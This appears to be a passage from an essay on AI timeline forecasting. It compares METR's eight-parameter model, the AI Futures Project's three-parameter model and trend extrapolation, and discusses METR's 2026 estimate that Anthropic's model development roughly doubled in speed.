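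METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that just one of the 33 parameters, which controls how fast the doubling time shrinks, can move the date of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2049. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The paper's simpler model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that the tasks left to humans are the bottleneck, as in Thorstad's example, and that the automated share of research follows an S-curve that approaches 100% as chips and software improve. The forecast depends most on how quickly better AI turns into more automation and on how fast software gets harder to improve, which is the question of diminishing returns. But even strongly diminishing returns delay the median date for 99% automation only to 2034.

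The complaint about 33 parameters resembles the case against regression with too many weights. But the modellers chose most of the parameters by judgment instead of fitting them to data, so the combined error from wrong guesses is a greater danger than overfitting. The simple model has the same problem because its inputs are also educated guesses, and nobody can test it on the past because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

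In August 2026 the AI Futures Project accepted part of the criticism, saying that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and introduced a model with only three parameters. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a speed-up of 20. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in spring 2028. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays that date by less than four months, while cutting the doubling time to three and a half months brings it forward by about six.

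Forecasts based on time horizons and on company revenue gave similar dates. The agreement is encouraging, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge they may have leaned towards their existing views.

### A break in the trend

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. By August, they estimated it at 70–90%.

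On November 5, METR published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model.

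That is a large error for a detailed model, but a straight-line forecast would have been further off because it allows for no acceleration.

The break itself is uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for overall progress were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the underlying benchmark index gave 1.9 for Anthropic's models but only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment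 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) calls the most informative.

Lifland and colleagues then made new forecasts of when AI could replace all of a leading company's human researchers. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also ran the full model and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027. That date may be too early, because the runs they kept came from the extreme end of the model's predictions. If the true acceleration is smaller than 1.7-fold, this selection favoured runs that are too fast. When they also required the runs to match slower progress in May, the predicted date moved later.

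A detailed structural model is still useful for questions that a trend line can't address. If companies stop doubling their research staff or the growth in computing power slows around 2029, as METR's simpler model assumes, a line drawn through the 2020s will be too steep. Forecasters can include that slowdown in a structural model, and they can use the model to estimate the effect of a government limit on computing power. They can also include a ceiling if there is evidence for one.

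For forecasts of AI capabilities a few months ahead, it is hard to improve on extrapolating the recent trend, which makes it a good baseline for more elaborate methods. Forecasts several years ahead depend heavily on assumptions about growth in computing power, diminishing returns and automation, so these need to be included, and it makes sense to average several models that handle them differently.

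The forecasts on record are very far apart. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and its experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. The superforecasters will have made another large error if it does arrive by then, but a forecaster who said 35% won't have been clearly wrong if it doesn't.
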